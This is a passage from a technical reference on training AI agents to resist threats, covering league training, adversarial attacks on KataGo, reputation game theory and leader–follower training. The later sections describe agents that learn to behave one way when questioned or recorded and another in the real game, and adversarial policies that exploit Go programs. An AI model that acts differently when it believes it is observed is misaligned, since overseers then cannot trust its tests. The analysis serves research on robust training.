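Later work found weaknesses that the league had missed. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues, points out that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar in the published Battle.net games by using unusual strategies such as the Cannon Rush, an early attack with gun turrets. AlphaStar rarely scouted, so it often did not know what its opponent was building.

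Huang and colleagues also rebuilt AlphaStar's league and found that its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. Vinyals and colleagues had also seen main exploiters do worse over time, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. The Cannon Rush losses suggest another explanation, that weaknesses remained but the exploiters had become too weak to find them. Similarly, if the threat-makers in a threat league stopped succeeding, the target might have become hard to extort, or the threat-makers might have stopped learning.

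ROA-Star addresses this by giving some exploiters a specific strategy to pursue until the next reset. One group starts from a copy of the main agent, takes strategies that the main agent often wins with, and refines the details of its play. Another group starts from the imitation network and takes strategies that the main agent has so far failed to carry out faithfully. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and rewards them for scouting.

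After ten days of training with the same computing resources, ROA-Star's main agent won 44% of games against its hardest opponent in either league, compared with 1% for the rebuilt AlphaStar. Their average win rates were much closer, at 84.1% and 70.2%. These results include the effect of the scouting changes, but in a separate comparison, the directed exploiters did better than exploiters with randomly chosen strategies.

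Huang and colleagues then ran a small test of the kind missing from the Battle.net evaluation. Three professional players each played 20 games against ROA-Star and could look for weaknesses as they played. ROA-Star won 12 games against one player and 10 against each of the other two. It led all three at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played.

In *Minimax Exploiter*, Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024) tried to make exploiters learn faster by changing their reward. A main agent usually has an estimate of how well it will do from any position. Their exploiter receives the normal game reward plus a small bonus that grows as this estimate falls. The bonus gives the exploiter feedback on its moves long before the game ends. The derivation assumes a zero-sum game, in which worse prospects for the main agent mean better prospects for the exploiter.

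In one-on-one fights in the video game *For Honor*, this method produced 16 successful exploiters in 100 hours, while ordinary exploiter training produced 13. The best main agent trained with this method beat the best one trained with ordinary exploiters in about 80% of 1,000 fights.

Two recent projects use parts of the league for other tasks. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin and Bronz, 2026) trained simulated drones to catch another drone that was learning to escape. Half the training episodes used the latest opponent, and the other half used past opponents weighted by (1 − x)². Drones trained this way caught the hardest evader in 88.4% of test episodes, compared with 22.5% for drones trained only against the latest opponent.

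The drones' reward was also not fully zero-sum, because neither side earned anything when its opponent crashed or left the arena. Otherwise, drones might have learned to force crashes instead of chasing and evading. Designers of a threat league face a similar choice about whether to reward an exploiter for harm to the target in itself.

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) added deliberately flawed opponents to a league of past poker agents and let the learning agent see every earlier hand it had played against its current opponent. In Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blind (the standard unit of betting) per hand from the flawed opponents, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained in the league alone. It also did better against flawed opponents it had never met. A threat-maker would need a similar ability to learn from a target's record.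 But the flawed players in this study never adapted, so none of them could learn to discourage exploitation.

### Repeated attack and defence in Go

League training is based on the assumption that an agent becomes robust by training against one exploit after another. Go is a good place to test this because Go programs are far stronger than people and the rules limit what an attacker can do.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) presented an attacker trained only to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. It won 97% of games against one version of KataGo, although amateur players can beat the attacker. It usually wins by exploiting KataGo's failure to recognise when a ring-shaped group of stones is in danger.

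KataGo's developer then started a small share of training games from positions like these, and the program learned to defend against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that training that attacker further, with 8% as much computation as the defence had used, raised its win rate against a defended KataGo from 0% to 92%. In February 2024, the developer added positions from two newer attackers. The researchers trained another attacker, which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

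Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of alternating training. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against the improved defender. Each defender quickly learned to win more than 95% of its games against the frozen attacker, and it could usually beat the earlier attackers too.

The final defender was still vulnerable to new attacks. The ninth attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separate attacker that had never played against any of the earlier defenders won 81% at 512 positions per move, using less than 5% of the defender's computation. Its ring-shaped trap would have looked much like the others to a person.

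The training did make attacks harder. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, the separate attacker won only 4% of its games and had stopped improving, whereas the original attacker had gone on to beat the undefended KataGo at that level of search. Using a different type of neural network did not remove the weakness either. A retrained attacker beat the new program in 78% of games.

These nine rounds used a single line of attackers, each continued from the last, without the resets or prioritized choice among saved players of AlphaStar's league. That may be why the attackers kept finding variations of the same trap. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a much larger collection of attacks, or using population methods such as PSRO. The computation required is an obstacle, since finding the attacks took 18 times as much as learning to defend against them. Researchers have since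 applied the same approach to language models, where *GPT-Red* (2026) reports steady gains against held-out attacks.

An agent that has learned to refuse many kinds of threat might likewise give in when it meets a new one. Testing it against the threat-makers from its own training would not reveal this, so developers would have to freeze the agent and train new threat-makers against it. Threats are also harder than Go in one way, because a Go program gives up little by learning to defend a ring of stones, while an agent that refuses a committed threat loses 3 more than one that gives in.

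### The unchanged recipe on the threat game

In AlphaStar's league, an exploiter's reward is the main agent's reward with the sign reversed. Suppose the same rule applied in the threat game, so that an exploiter earned whatever the target lost. It would get 0 for leaving the target alone, 2 if it threatened and the target paid, and 5 if it threatened and the target refused. Against a target that refuses with probability r, a threat would earn it

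2(1 − r) + 5r = 2 + 3r.

This is always positive and rises with r, so refusing would make threats more attractive. A target that always refused would be the most profitable to threaten, and in the league, its refusals would count as the kind of weakness exploiters are meant to find.

Under this reward, the only equilibrium is for the exploiter to always threaten and the target to always pay. Training methods with convergence guarantees for zero-sum games would reliably converge to it. In Schelling's terms, the exploiter would be issuing warnings instead of threats, because it would gain from carrying out the harm.

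The obvious fix is to reward exploiters for their own gains, so that a refused threat costs them 1. Even a small reward for harming the target could undo this. Suppose an exploiter gets its own payoff plus β times whatever the target loses. Threatening a target that always refuses then earns

−1 + 5β,

which is positive once β exceeds 1/5. Beyond that point, no refusal rate can deter the exploiter. At β = 0.1 the target can still deter it, but has to refuse about 81% of the time instead of 67%. Designers who borrowed ideas from the Minimax Exploiter would need to watch for this, since its bonus also depends on how badly the main agent expects to do.

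#### Weighting towards the hardest opponents

Changing the exploiters' reward would not change the main agent's choice of opponents. Max-min scores the target's policy by its result against the worst possible opponent, which in the threat game is one that always threatens. Paying loses less than refusing against that opponent, so paying is the max-min choice. The calculation ignores the threat-maker's gains and losses, so it cannot account for deterrence.

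The selection formula has the same effect. It takes a score between 0 and 1 for each opponent, but the threat game has no winner. One option is to rescale the target's payoff so that −5 becomes 0 and 0 becomes 1. (Gavin and Bronz did something similar with the time a drone took to catch its target.) A threat-maker that leaves the target alone then counts as an opponent the target always beats, so its weight under (1 − x)^p is zero.

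Suppose the league holds ten frozen threat-makers, nine that leave the target alone and one that always threatens. With uniform sampling, the target's average reward per episode is 0.3 lower if it refuses than if it gives in. With prioritized sampling, the target plays only the one that threatens, and the difference grows to 3. The other nine might leave the target alone because earlier versions of it refused, but the target would never play them.

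In the five-round game, selective threat-makers give up after one refusal, so a refuser loses 5 to each of them and 25 to each indiscriminate threat-maker. With the same kind of rescaling, (1 − x)² gives an indiscriminate threat-maker 25 times the weight of a selective one. Even if 90% of the league were selective, the refuser would play about 74% of its prioritized games against indiscriminate opponents and would do better to pay.

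Under the (1 − x)² weighting, a target that already refuses has reason to continue only if more than about 98.7% of the threat-makers are selective, compared with 75% under uniform sampling. A target that pays loses 10 to both kinds of threat-maker, so it meets them in their true proportions and has reason to start refusing once more than 75% are selective. When the selective share is between 75% and 98.7%, training could push payers towards refusing and refusers back towards paying.

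AlphaStar's other weighting, x(1 − x), would have the opposite effect. It gives zero weight to any opponent against which the refuser gets the worst possible score, so the refuser would meet only selective threat-makers and keep refusing. This would protect refusal by leaving out the opponents that damage it most, and the result depends on how the designer scales the payoffs. A league that used this weighting would need a separate test against indiscriminate threat-makers.

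#### Frozen players and the 70% rule

The rule for saving exploiters could fill the league with players that always threaten. If an exploiter "wins" whenever the target loses points, one that always threatens wins every game, whether the target pays or refuses. It passes the 70% mark at once, the league saves a copy, and the exploiter resets and repeats this. If the exploiter must gain points to win, it can never pass the mark against a committed refuser. The league then saves a copy at the time limit, when the exploiter has probably learned to make no threats, and prioritized sampling does not select that copy.

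AlphaStar's main agents play up to 65% of their games against frozen players, and refusing cannot deter a frozen copy that always threatens. In the other 35%, the case most favourable to refusal is one where a current threat-maker stops as soon as the target refuses two thirds of the time. Even then, if all the frozen copies always threaten, the target averages −2.6 at that refusal rate and −3.25 if it always refuses, compared with −2 if it always pays.

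Copies that always threaten would have to make up fewer than half of the target's games for refusing two thirds of the time to do better than paying. If the target always refuses, the limit is two fifths.

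## Chain-store and ultimatum games: when a record of refusing pays

Refusing a frozen threat-maker does not prevent the next threat. Suppose instead that every threat-maker can look up the target's past answers before deciding whether to threaten. Economists have studied this situation since the 1970s, using the example of a chain of shops that faces new competitors. In their models, a record can make refusing worthwhile, but only if the target cares about later encounters and the threat-makers are not certain what kind of target they face.

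### The chain-store paradox

*The chain store paradox* (Selten, 1978) describes a chain with a branch in each of 20 towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war that hurts both. Later competitors can see what happened in earlier towns.

The threat game has the same structure, with the chain as the target and the competitors as threat-makers. Opening a shop corresponds to making a threat, sharing the market to paying, and starting a price war to refusing. Intuitively, the chain should fight the first few competitors to deter the rest.

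Backward induction, which reasons from the last round to the first, leads to the opposite conclusion. Suppose 20 threat-makers each meet the target once, in turn. When the twentieth threatens, nobody is left to deter, so the target pays 2 to avoid losing 5. The twentieth threat-maker foresees this and threatens. Since the twentieth will threaten regardless of what happened before, the target also gains nothing by refusing the nineteenth, which foresees this and threatens too. The same reasoning applies back to the first. The target pays every time and loses 40 in total, although it would have lost only 5 if refusing the first threat had deterred the other 19.

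The argument does not allow for learning. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a competitor who has watched the chain fight every previous entrant must still be certain that it will not fight the next one. In an earlier working paper, *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) called the gap between theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing" and thought that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

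If there is no last encounter, the argument cannot start. Milgrom and Roberts show that deterrence is then one of many equilibria, which leaves open why anyone should expect it. Dekel and Farrell (1990), in *One-Sided Patience with One-Sided Communication Does Not Justify Stackelberg Equilibrium*, argue that patience alone is not a good enough reason to expect it. A patient player who can choose which equilibrium everyone follows can presumably change that choice later. In the threat game, a target might choose an equilibrium in which paying once brings endless threats. After paying, it would want to switch to a better one, so the prospect of endless threats would not stop it from paying.

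### A small doubt about the target

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) keeps the players rational, but its competitors think there is a small chance that the chain enjoys price wars and will always fight. An ordinary chain can exploit this doubt by fighting too. The first time it shares a market, it reveals that it is ordinary, and every later competitor enters.

The model assumes that everyone knows how many encounters there will be, that each competitor sees all earlier moves, and that the chain cares equally about every encounter. Kreps and Wilson also require beliefs to be plausible, meaning that a price war never makes competitors think the chain is less tough. Under these assumptions, competitors stay out until near the end. In one example, competitors think there is a one in a thousand chance that the chain is committed to fighting, and they stay out as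 long as more than ten encounters remain. The length of the final stretch, when competitors might enter, does not depend on how many encounters came before it, so over a long enough series the chain earns nearly as much per encounter as if nobody ever challenged it.

Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with observing that it is enough for competitors to be unsure what the other competitors know, even if each of them is sure of the chain's own preferences.

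Milgrom and Roberts independently reached a similar result with a model that comes closer to a mixed population of threat-makers. In their model, competitors allow for a small chance that the chain always fights or always shares the market. The chain discounts future profits, and some competitors may have such poor alternatives that they enter even when they are sure of a price war. The model has only one equilibrium in which all players act rationally at every stage.

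Whether any chain builds a reputation in this model depends on its discount factor, the weight it gives to a payoff in the next encounter compared with the same payoff now. Translated into the threat game, the condition is that

discount factor × share of threat-makers that can be deterred > 0.6.

If 10% of threat-makers threaten regardless of the target's record, the discount factor has to be above about 0.67 for refusing to be worthwhile. If 40% do, no discount factor is high enough. This is the same 40% limit that applied to frozen copies in AlphaStar's league, because a record of refusing cannot deter a threat-maker that ignores it.

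Milgrom and Roberts mention some possible real cases, the "fighting ships" that shipping companies used to undercut newcomers in the early twentieth century. They add that it is hard to tell whether the companies meant to deter anyone else from entering.

Kreps and Wilson concede that reputation is powerful in their model partly because a single concession destroys it. They also suspect that a theorist could get almost any outcome by choosing the right initial doubt. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides by Wolitzky (2024), describes a 1986 theorem that supports this suspicion for games between long-lived players. For instance, a small chance that the chain always shares would not deter anyone. In a threat league, the initial doubt would come from the targets that threat-makers meet in training, so the developers would be choosing it, intentionally or not.

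### How many refusals it takes

If a single observed refusal ends the threats, refusing loses 5 once and is the better policy from the third encounter onwards, as it was against the selective threat-maker.

If the encounters have no fixed end and the target has a discount factor of δ, always paying costs 2/(1 − δ), which is more than 5 when δ is above 0.6. Kreps and Wilson's condition for a chain store that discounts future payoffs gives the same threshold, even though an ordinary target in their model only pretends to be committed.

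If the threats end after m refusals, refusing loses 5m in total, so it is better than paying only if there are more than 2.5m encounters. With discounting, the condition becomes δᵐ > 0.6.

A theorem in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1989) can be used to put an upper limit on m. In the theorem, a long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom cares only about its own encounter. The opponents see all past play and assign some positive probability, however small, to the player always taking the action it would most like to commit to. As the player's discount factor approaches 1, its payoff in any equilibrium is close to what that commitment would earn, or higher. This holds even if the opponents think the player might be committed to something else.

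The proof, as Wolitzky presents it, counts surprises. A threat-maker threatens only if it thinks the probability of refusal is at most 2/3. If the target then refuses, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) multiplies the estimated chance that the target is a committed refuser by at least 1.5. That estimate can never go above 1, so the target can surprise only a limited number of threat-makers before the rest stop threatening:

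| Initial chance of a committed refuser | Most refusals needed (m) | Encounters for refusing to win | Discount factor for refusing to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 5 | 13 | above 0.90 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 | 28 | above 0.95 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17 | 43 | above 0.97 |

These are worst cases. The initial doubt can be very small because the number of refusals grows only logarithmically as the doubt shrinks. The refusals only have to convince threat-makers that the target will refuse the next threat, not that it is truly committed.

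Levine and Fudenberg caution that when players don't move at the same time, observers may be unable to tell two strategies apart. In the threat game, a target that nobody threatens looks the same whether it would pay or refuse. This does no harm here, because observers fail to learn which it would do only when nobody threatens it, which is the outcome it wants. The caveat would matter for a target that also wanted a reputation for accepting fair offers, because it could not earn that reputation if nobody made it a fair offer.

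All of these results assume that the target cares about later encounters. If reward is per episode and each episode has only one encounter, the target's discount factor is effectively zero, and it will give in however complete the record is. Training therefore still needs the longer episodes that made refusing worthwhile against selective threat-makers, but with a record, those episodes can contain a series of different threat-makers instead of repeated threats from one.

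### The evolutionary ultimatum game

Players in the chain-store models reason about each other's beliefs, whereas agents in a league learn by trial and error. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) studies reputation without assuming that players reason.

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. As with refusing a threat, rejecting a low offer hurts both sides and makes sense only if it improves how others treat the responder later. A responder who cared only about the money in a single game would accept anything above zero. But in experiments, most people offer 40–50%, and about half of responders reject offers below 30%.

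Each simulated player had two numbers, the share it offered as proposer and the smallest share it would accept as responder. In each generation, 100 players met in random pairs, and each played an average of 50 games in each role. Players then left offspring in proportion to their total winnings, and the offspring inherited both numbers with small random changes.

When proposers knew nothing about responders, offers and demands fell close to zero. Nowak and colleagues then let a fraction of the population learn of each accepted offer. A proposer now offered the smaller of its usual share and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten it offered slightly less, to test whether the responder would accept. As the informed fraction rose, offers and demands moved towards an even split.

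A simpler version with only two possible offers, high and low, shows why. When everyone makes high offers and proposers don't know what each responder would accept, responders who would accept a low offer do just as well as those who would reject it. The share who would accept can therefore drift upwards until low offers become profitable. The same drift undermined refusal in the threat game once threats had stopped. If proposers sometimes find out who would accept a low offer, and make those players one, those players earn less and selection favours players who insist on a high offer.

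Information does not guarantee that fair players will take over. A population of players who offer and accept little can resist a few fair ones. When the high offer is 40%, and proposers cut it by an average of 10 percentage points for responders they might exploit, fair players replace low-offer players only if they start as more than 30% of the population.

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak reported the same pattern in a wider group of games in *Reward and punishment* (2001). Neither punishment nor reward alone produced cooperation, but adding reputation could. Two of the three had also worked on the earlier paper, so this result is more an extension than an independent check.

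Fairness was easier to evolve in the model than refusal would be in a threat league, partly because selection acted on a player's winnings over about 100 games, which included the later benefit of a rejection. A responder could also raise its demands gradually, since turning down an offer of 1% costs only 1%. In the threat game, every refusal costs 3 more than paying.

Nowak and colleagues also required players to demand no more as responders than they kept as proposers. Without this restriction, full information leaves responders with almost everything, so the even split was partly a result of the restriction. An agent with a reputation for refusing could similarly use it against fair offers and lawful demands, since having that record does not limit what the agent refuses.

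The record in this model listed only acceptances. A responder with no history looked the same as one that had rejected every low offer, so newcomers started with a good reputation. A threat league that logged only payments would give new targets the same advantage, at least until a threat-maker tested them.

### Noisy records and false reputations

Records can be wrong. Suppose that some targets always refuse and the rest always pay, and that each threat-maker gets one reading of a target's record, which shows the wrong type 20% of the time. Threat-makers know what share of all targets are refusers and threaten whenever they expect to gain. The result depends on that share:

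| Share of refusers | Whom threat-makers threaten | Refuser's average | Payer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Everyone | −5 | −2 |
| Between 1/3 and 8/9 | Targets that look like payers | −1 | −1.6 |
| Above 8/9 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |

When refusers are rare, a record that marks an agent as a refuser is too likely to be wrong to deter anyone, so refusing loses. Developers would have to put enough refusers into the population to get past this point, though they would need fewer if the record were more accurate. With a 5% error rate, the middle range runs from about 10% to 97% refusers.

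In the middle range, refusing does better as long as fewer than two readings in seven are wrong. Mistaking a refuser for a payer lowers the refuser's payoff by 5, whereas mistaking a payer for a refuser raises the payer's payoff by only 2.

At the top of the table, payers are so rare that threat-makers assume any record marking someone as a payer is an error, and they threaten no one. Refusing then earns no more than paying, so the share of refusers can drift. But if that share falls just below 8/9, threat-makers start threatening apparent payers again, and refusing once more earns more than paying. Without a record, nothing corrects the drift in this way.

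Wolitzky writes that Fudenberg and Levine's guarantee has a counterpart for noisy observation, so at the start of the game a patient player can still expect to do well. However, the reputation may not last. A 2004 theorem by Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson covers commitments that a player would rather break once others believe in them. After a long run of good behaviour, one bad entry in the record looks like noise, so the player gives in to temptation now and then. Over time, these lapses wear away the reputation.

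A target that nobody threatens has no such temptation, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the threat game. But if a few threats keep arriving, a target with a long history of refusals could give in to some of them and expect threat-makers to assume the record was wrong. One remedy in the literature is a small, constant chance that a new player of unknown type replaces the old one, which keeps opponents from ever becoming certain of the player's type. Regular updates to the target's parameters might have a similar effect in a league.

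False reputations can also come from deliberate imitation. The ordinary chain in Kreps and Wilson's model is not committed to fighting, but it fights while there are later competitors to deter and gives in to the last one. A target trained with a record might likewise learn to refuse only when the refusal will be recorded and enough encounters remain. It would look like a committed refuser in most tests, so developers would need to include unrecorded threats and threats in the final encounter.

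Announcements are even easier to fake. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that both sides want to appear resolute whatever they intend, so observers should give weight only to strong signals. A public promise never to pay can still help if breaking it would damage the target's credibility, because the target then has more to lose by giving in.

### When threat-makers want a reputation too

The rules of the threat game commit the threat-maker to carrying out its threat. Without that commitment, a threat-maker may have to earn a reputation for following through. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat makes later threats more credible and may inspire fear, but also makes others less willing to cooperate. The essay says the overall effect is probably bad for the threat-maker in most cases, though this is far from clear.

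The payoffs of the threat game favour the threat-maker when both sides are trying to build a reputation. Suppose a threat-maker who backs down after a refusal gets 0 but loses all credibility, while one who carries out the threat once makes every later target give in. Carrying it out means losing 1 now and gaining 2 in each later encounter, which is worthwhile at any discount factor above 1/3. For the target, refusing is worthwhile only at a discount factor above 0.6.

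Kreps and Wilson analysed a contest in which the same two players meet repeatedly and each may be committed. A player who is not committed hopes the other will give in first. Kreps and Wilson compare the result to a game of "chicken", in which each side accepts losses in every round for a small chance that the other is about to give in.

In the continuous-time version of their model, the players' initial reputations determine who has the advantage. With the threat game's payoffs, the two sides are evenly matched when the chance that the threat-maker is committed equals the cube of the chance that the target is. If the target has a 10% chance of being a committed refuser, the threat-maker needs only a 0.1% chance of being committed to match it. The target needs the stronger reputation because another round of conflict leaves it 3 worse off than paying would, but leaves the threat-maker only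 1 worse off than staying away would, while each gains 2 per encounter if the other gives in. If both start at 10%, the target gives in immediately about 78% of the time.

This contest requires both sides to have a stake in later rounds. Kreps and Wilson also considered competitors of the same type who each play only once. The first of them nearly always stays out unless it is committed to entering, because it would suffer the losses from a fight and later competitors would get the benefit. A league could create this asymmetry by resetting its threat-makers often, as AlphaStar's league did with its main exploiters, and by hiding their identities from the target. The target would keep its record throughout.

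Threat-makers that persist and plan ahead are generally harder to deter. Levine and Fudenberg's theorem can fail against a patient opponent, because the opponent may worry that the other player will change its behaviour once the opponent complies. Wolitzky describes an exception, due to Schmidt (1993), for commitments that hold the opponent to the lowest payoff anyone could force on it. Refusing threats meets this condition, because a threat-maker can always get 0 by leaving the target alone and can never get more than 0 from a refuser. A target that is much more patient than the threat-maker can therefore still deter it, provided the target has no doubts about the threat-maker's motives. When both sides are equally patient and building reputations, the guarantee can fail even if they want the same outcome. Wolitzky describes such games as "subtle and not well-understood".

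## Leader–follower training: threat-makers that respond to the target's policy

A record of refusals deters threats only over a series of encounters, and the target suffers the consequences of each refusal along the way. In leader–follower training, the threat-maker learns how the target responds to threats and adapts before the target starts to earn reward. Refusing can then earn more reward than giving in within a single training episode, although a target that starts out giving in may never discover this.

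### Who commits first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to a policy. The other, the follower, knows that policy and plays a best response to it. The leader picks the policy that earns it the most given that response.

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) give the example of two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 from eating together at their own favourite, 1 from eating together at the other's, and 0 from eating alone. Eating together at either restaurant is an ordinary equilibrium. But if one of them, the leader, firmly commits to her favourite, the other does best by joining her, so the leader gets 2.

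In the threat game, too, whoever leads gets the equilibrium it prefers. If the target leads, it commits to refusing, so the threat-maker leaves it alone. The target gives in when the threat-maker leads and commits to threatening.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* found no obvious way to settle which side commits first. In leader–follower training, the developers settle it by making the target the leader. This doesn't stop a threat-maker outside training from committing itself before it has learned anything about the target.

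### Rehearsal and play

Gerstgrasser and Parkes require the training procedure to find the followers' best response to every policy the leader might try, and to score the leader against that response. Under these two conditions, the highest-scoring policy is the leader's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium.

These conditions don't guarantee that reinforcement learning will find the best policy. For that, Gerstgrasser and Parkes add a requirement on how followers get their information. A follower may show the leader a situation and observe what it does, but may not read the leader's policy directly from its parameters. They then build each of the leader's training episodes from two segments:

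1. In the opening segment, the followers question the leader until they have found their best response. The leader receives no reward.
2. In the final segment, leader and followers play the original game once, with the followers' policies now fixed. The leader receives its normal reward.

The leader's episode covers both segments, so an ordinary reinforcement learner can connect its answers in the opening segment to their effect on the followers' behavior in the final one.

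Suppose a threat-maker asks the target a single question in the opening segment: what would you do if I threatened you? If the target refuses, the threat-maker leaves it alone in the final segment. If the target pays, it makes a real threat. With a refusal rate of r, the target's average reward from each choice onwards is:

| Where the target chooses | After paying | After refusing |
|---|---|---|
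| Opening question | −(2 + 3r) | 0 |
| Real threat | −2 | −5 |

The opening question always teaches the target to refuse, and a real threat always teaches it to pay. Since the target uses the same policy in both segments, the two lessons compete. Its expected reward per episode is −(1 − r)(2 + 3r), which rises with r once r is above 1/6. A target that starts by answering at random would therefore learn to refuse every time, while one that starts by always paying would go on paying. (These results, like the other threat-game figures below, are this reference's own arithmetic and not the outcome of an experiment.)

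Training followers from scratch in every opening segment is slow. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead trained one follower in advance against thousands of random leader policies, giving it each leader's answers to a fixed list of questions. The follower learned to respond well to any set of answers, so during the leader's own training it only had to be given the leader's current answers, with no retraining. A threat-maker could likewise practise on targets with many different refusal rates before facing the one the developers want to train.

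They tested this on 12 two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, each repeated for ten steps with players who remembered only the previous step. The leader earned rewards at or near the theoretical best after about 50,000 steps of play, including the follower's advance training. An earlier method by Balaguer and colleagues did about as well, but they reported its results only at 1.28 billion steps and published no learning curves, so it may have got there sooner. A third method, whose followers learned from scratch each time, needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the best reward after 2 million.

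As a check, Gerstgrasser and Parkes froze each trained leader and kept training the follower against it. The follower did not improve, except in experiments they had designed to fail.

A larger experiment more closely resembles refusing a threat. In a modified version of the video game *Space Invaders*, players needed bullets to shoot, but only one player received them. That player earned 0.1 for each alien it hit, and the other earned 1, so both could gain if the first sold its bullets to the second. When the seller led, it learned to charge nearly everything a bullet was worth to the buyer. When the buyer led, it learned to refuse any price much above what the bullet was worth to the seller, and the seller learned to charge little. A buyer offered a bullet for 0.75 would usually gain by accepting, but it did better with a policy of refusing such offers.

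Refusing lost this buyer at most the profit from one bullet, though, whereas refusing a committed threat leaves the target 3 worse off than paying. The method also worked because a few questions could reveal everything relevant about the leader's policy. No short list of questions could do that for a target that faces threats in ordinary language. For cases like that, Gerstgrasser and Parkes suggest followers that infer the leader's policy from experience.

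*A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (2026) later applied the same way of scoring the leader to language-model agents, and it lets the follower respond again whenever the leader's policy changes. PSRO's best-response step, by contrast, keeps the threat-makers frozen while the target tries out refusing. But the Stackelberg framework doesn't bound how far the leader's actual reward can fall short when the follower's response is only approximately best, as it usually would be with trained threat-makers.

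Followers also need to plan ahead. According to *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025), one prominent set of algorithms assumes followers who consider only the current step. Such algorithms could not produce a threat-maker that carries out one threat to make later targets believe its threats.

### What breaks the method

The target must behave the same way during questioning and in the real game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested what happens otherwise by telling a leader whether questioning had ended. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this leader answered the questions as if it would cooperate with cooperators and retaliate against defectors. The follower therefore cooperated, and the leader then defected throughout the real game. It earned much more than an honest leader, but the result was not a Stackelberg equilibrium, because the follower was responding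 to a policy that the leader didn't have.

A target that could tell the segments apart would similarly learn to refuse in rehearsal and pay in the final segment. Its training reward would be high, because threat-makers would see it refuse in rehearsal and then not threaten it. If 5% of final segments contained a threat anyway, this target would lose 0.1 per episode on average, while one that refused in both would lose 0.25, so training would favour the first policy. After training, there would be no rehearsal to deter threat-makers, and the target would pay the first time one threatened it.

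The leader can tell the two segments apart from something as simple as a step counter. Gerstgrasser and Parkes recommend wiping the leader's memory between questions, or penalizing it for acting differently in the two segments. Wiping its memory would not be enough if the questions looked different from real threats.

Counting reward during the opening segment would also defeat the purpose. With one rewarded question, a target that always refuses loses 5 in the opening segment and nothing afterwards, while one that always pays loses 2 in each. Paying comes out ahead by 1, and each further rewarded question widens the gap by 3. Gerstgrasser and Parkes found a similar failure in a version of the restaurant game, where a leader that was rewarded while its follower was still learning could not reliably find the equilibrium. They accept that a designer may sometimes want to count this period,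 for instance when the followers are people who need time to adjust. The same applies to a target that has to earn its reputation in real encounters.

Followers should start training from scratch each time the leader's policy changes. Letting them continue from their last policy would save time, but in the restaurant game the pair could then settle on the follower's favourite restaurant. Similarly, a threat-maker that had learned to threaten every time could fail to adapt when the target began to refuse.

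The least obvious failure comes from leaving out the opening segment and letting the follower respond perfectly from the first step. Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that two standard kinds of reinforcement learning can then fail to find the leader's best policy. They used a prisoner's dilemma in which the leader always gets 1 more in the current round by cooperating. Its best policy is to cooperate but retaliate against defection, because the follower then never defects. But this also means the leader never sees its retaliation have any effect. The follower defects only when the leader's current policy is too weak to prevent it, and in those episodes each retaliation only lowers the leader's reward by 1, so the leader learns not to retaliate.

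The threat game has the same gap, because a target that refuses often enough to stop the threats never sees that its refusals stopped them. The opening question fills this gap by showing the target at least one refusal followed by a peaceful game.

Evolutionary methods also avoid the problem, by making random changes to a whole policy and keeping those that raise its total reward, without working out which actions raised it. In Gerstgrasser and Parkes's experiments, an evolutionary method learned successfully with the questions hidden, while reinforcement learning failed with every algorithm and learning rate they tried.

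### A graded response

A threat-maker that plays an exact best response stops threatening the moment r reaches 2/3, so the target gets no sign of progress before that point. A trained threat-maker would probably respond more gradually. Let its threat rate be

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(2 − 3r))),

where 2 − 3r is what it expects to gain from a threat and k measures how sharply it reacts to that expectation. At k = 0 it threatens half the time whatever the target does, and as k grows its behaviour approaches a best response. Economists call this kind of choice a quantal response, and *Actions Speak What You Want* (2023) develops a way for a leader to learn the best policy against followers who choose like this, using only their observed choices to infer what they want.

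The target's expected reward is still −q(2 + 3r), but q now falls as r rises. The slope of the reward is therefore

3q[k(2 + 3r)(1 − q) − 1].

The −1 in the brackets is the immediate loss from refusing, and the term before it is the benefit from fewer threats. A learner with per-episode reward and no opening segment is trained only on the loss. Leader–follower training includes the benefit, but the benefit is small when the target rarely refuses. At r = 0 the slope is negative for every k, since 2k/(1 + exp(2k)) never exceeds about 0.28. When k is small, the threat-maker barely reacts to the first few refusals, and when k is large, threatening is still so reliably profitable that a few refusals don't deter it.

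If k is below about 0.34, the slope is negative at every refusal rate, so always paying is best. For larger k, it turns positive at some refusal rate and stays positive from there on. The reward then has a valley in the middle, and the best policy is at one end or the other:

| k | Always paying | Always refusing | Slope favours refusing above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.46 | −1.89 | r = 0.67 |
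| 1 | −1.76 | −1.34 | r = 0.40 |
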